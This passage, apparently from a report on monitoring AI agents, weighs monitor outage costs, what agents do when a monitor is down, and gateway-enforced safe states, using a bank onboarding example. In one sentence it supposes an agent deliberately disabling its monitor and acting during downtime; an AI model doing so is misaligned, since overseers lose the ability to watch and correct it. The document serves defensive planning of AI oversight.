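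The outage is a good argument against giving one monitor unlimited power over many companies, but it is a weak argument against monitoring itself, because nobody knows how much the attacks that Falcon had stopped would have cost. Buyers should still count the risk of an outage. In the break-even example, a 1% yearly chance that the monitor causes a $5 million outage adds $50,000 to its expected cost, which turns the $10,000 gain into a $40,000 loss.

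If the ten banks in the break-even example shared a monitor to save money, an outage like this one could stop onboarding at all of them on the same morning.

### When the monitor fails

A company has to decide in advance what its agents do while the monitor is down. If they stop, a fault in the monitor interrupts the business, but if they continue, they run unmonitored. A monitor that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, and an attacker or an agent that disabled it deliberately would choose those hours to act.

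An after-the-fact monitor can run on a separate machine and read copies of the log, so it doesn't have to interrupt the agent's work. If that machine fails, the agent keeps working, and the monitor can catch up later as long as the log was saved elsewhere. A blocking monitor can't be separated as completely, because the agent has to wait for its approval.

The bank could define a safe state that limits the agent without stopping it. While the blocking monitor was down, the agent could still read documents it already had and draft reports, but it could not log in to outside services or send anything. The gateway would enforce these limits, so the agent would not have to recognise the failure itself. Urgent cases would go to a member of staff.

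Evidence for this kind of fallback comes mostly from failures of AI systems, not of their monitors. Cook and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. When it failed, specialists drew the outlines themselves, and the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The work continued only because the clinic still employed people who knew how to do it. If the bank let its onboarding staff go after introducing the agent, it would have nobody to take the urgent cases. The bank can test the fallback by switching the monitor off for an hour on a quiet day and checking that the agent's logins stop and its drafting continues.
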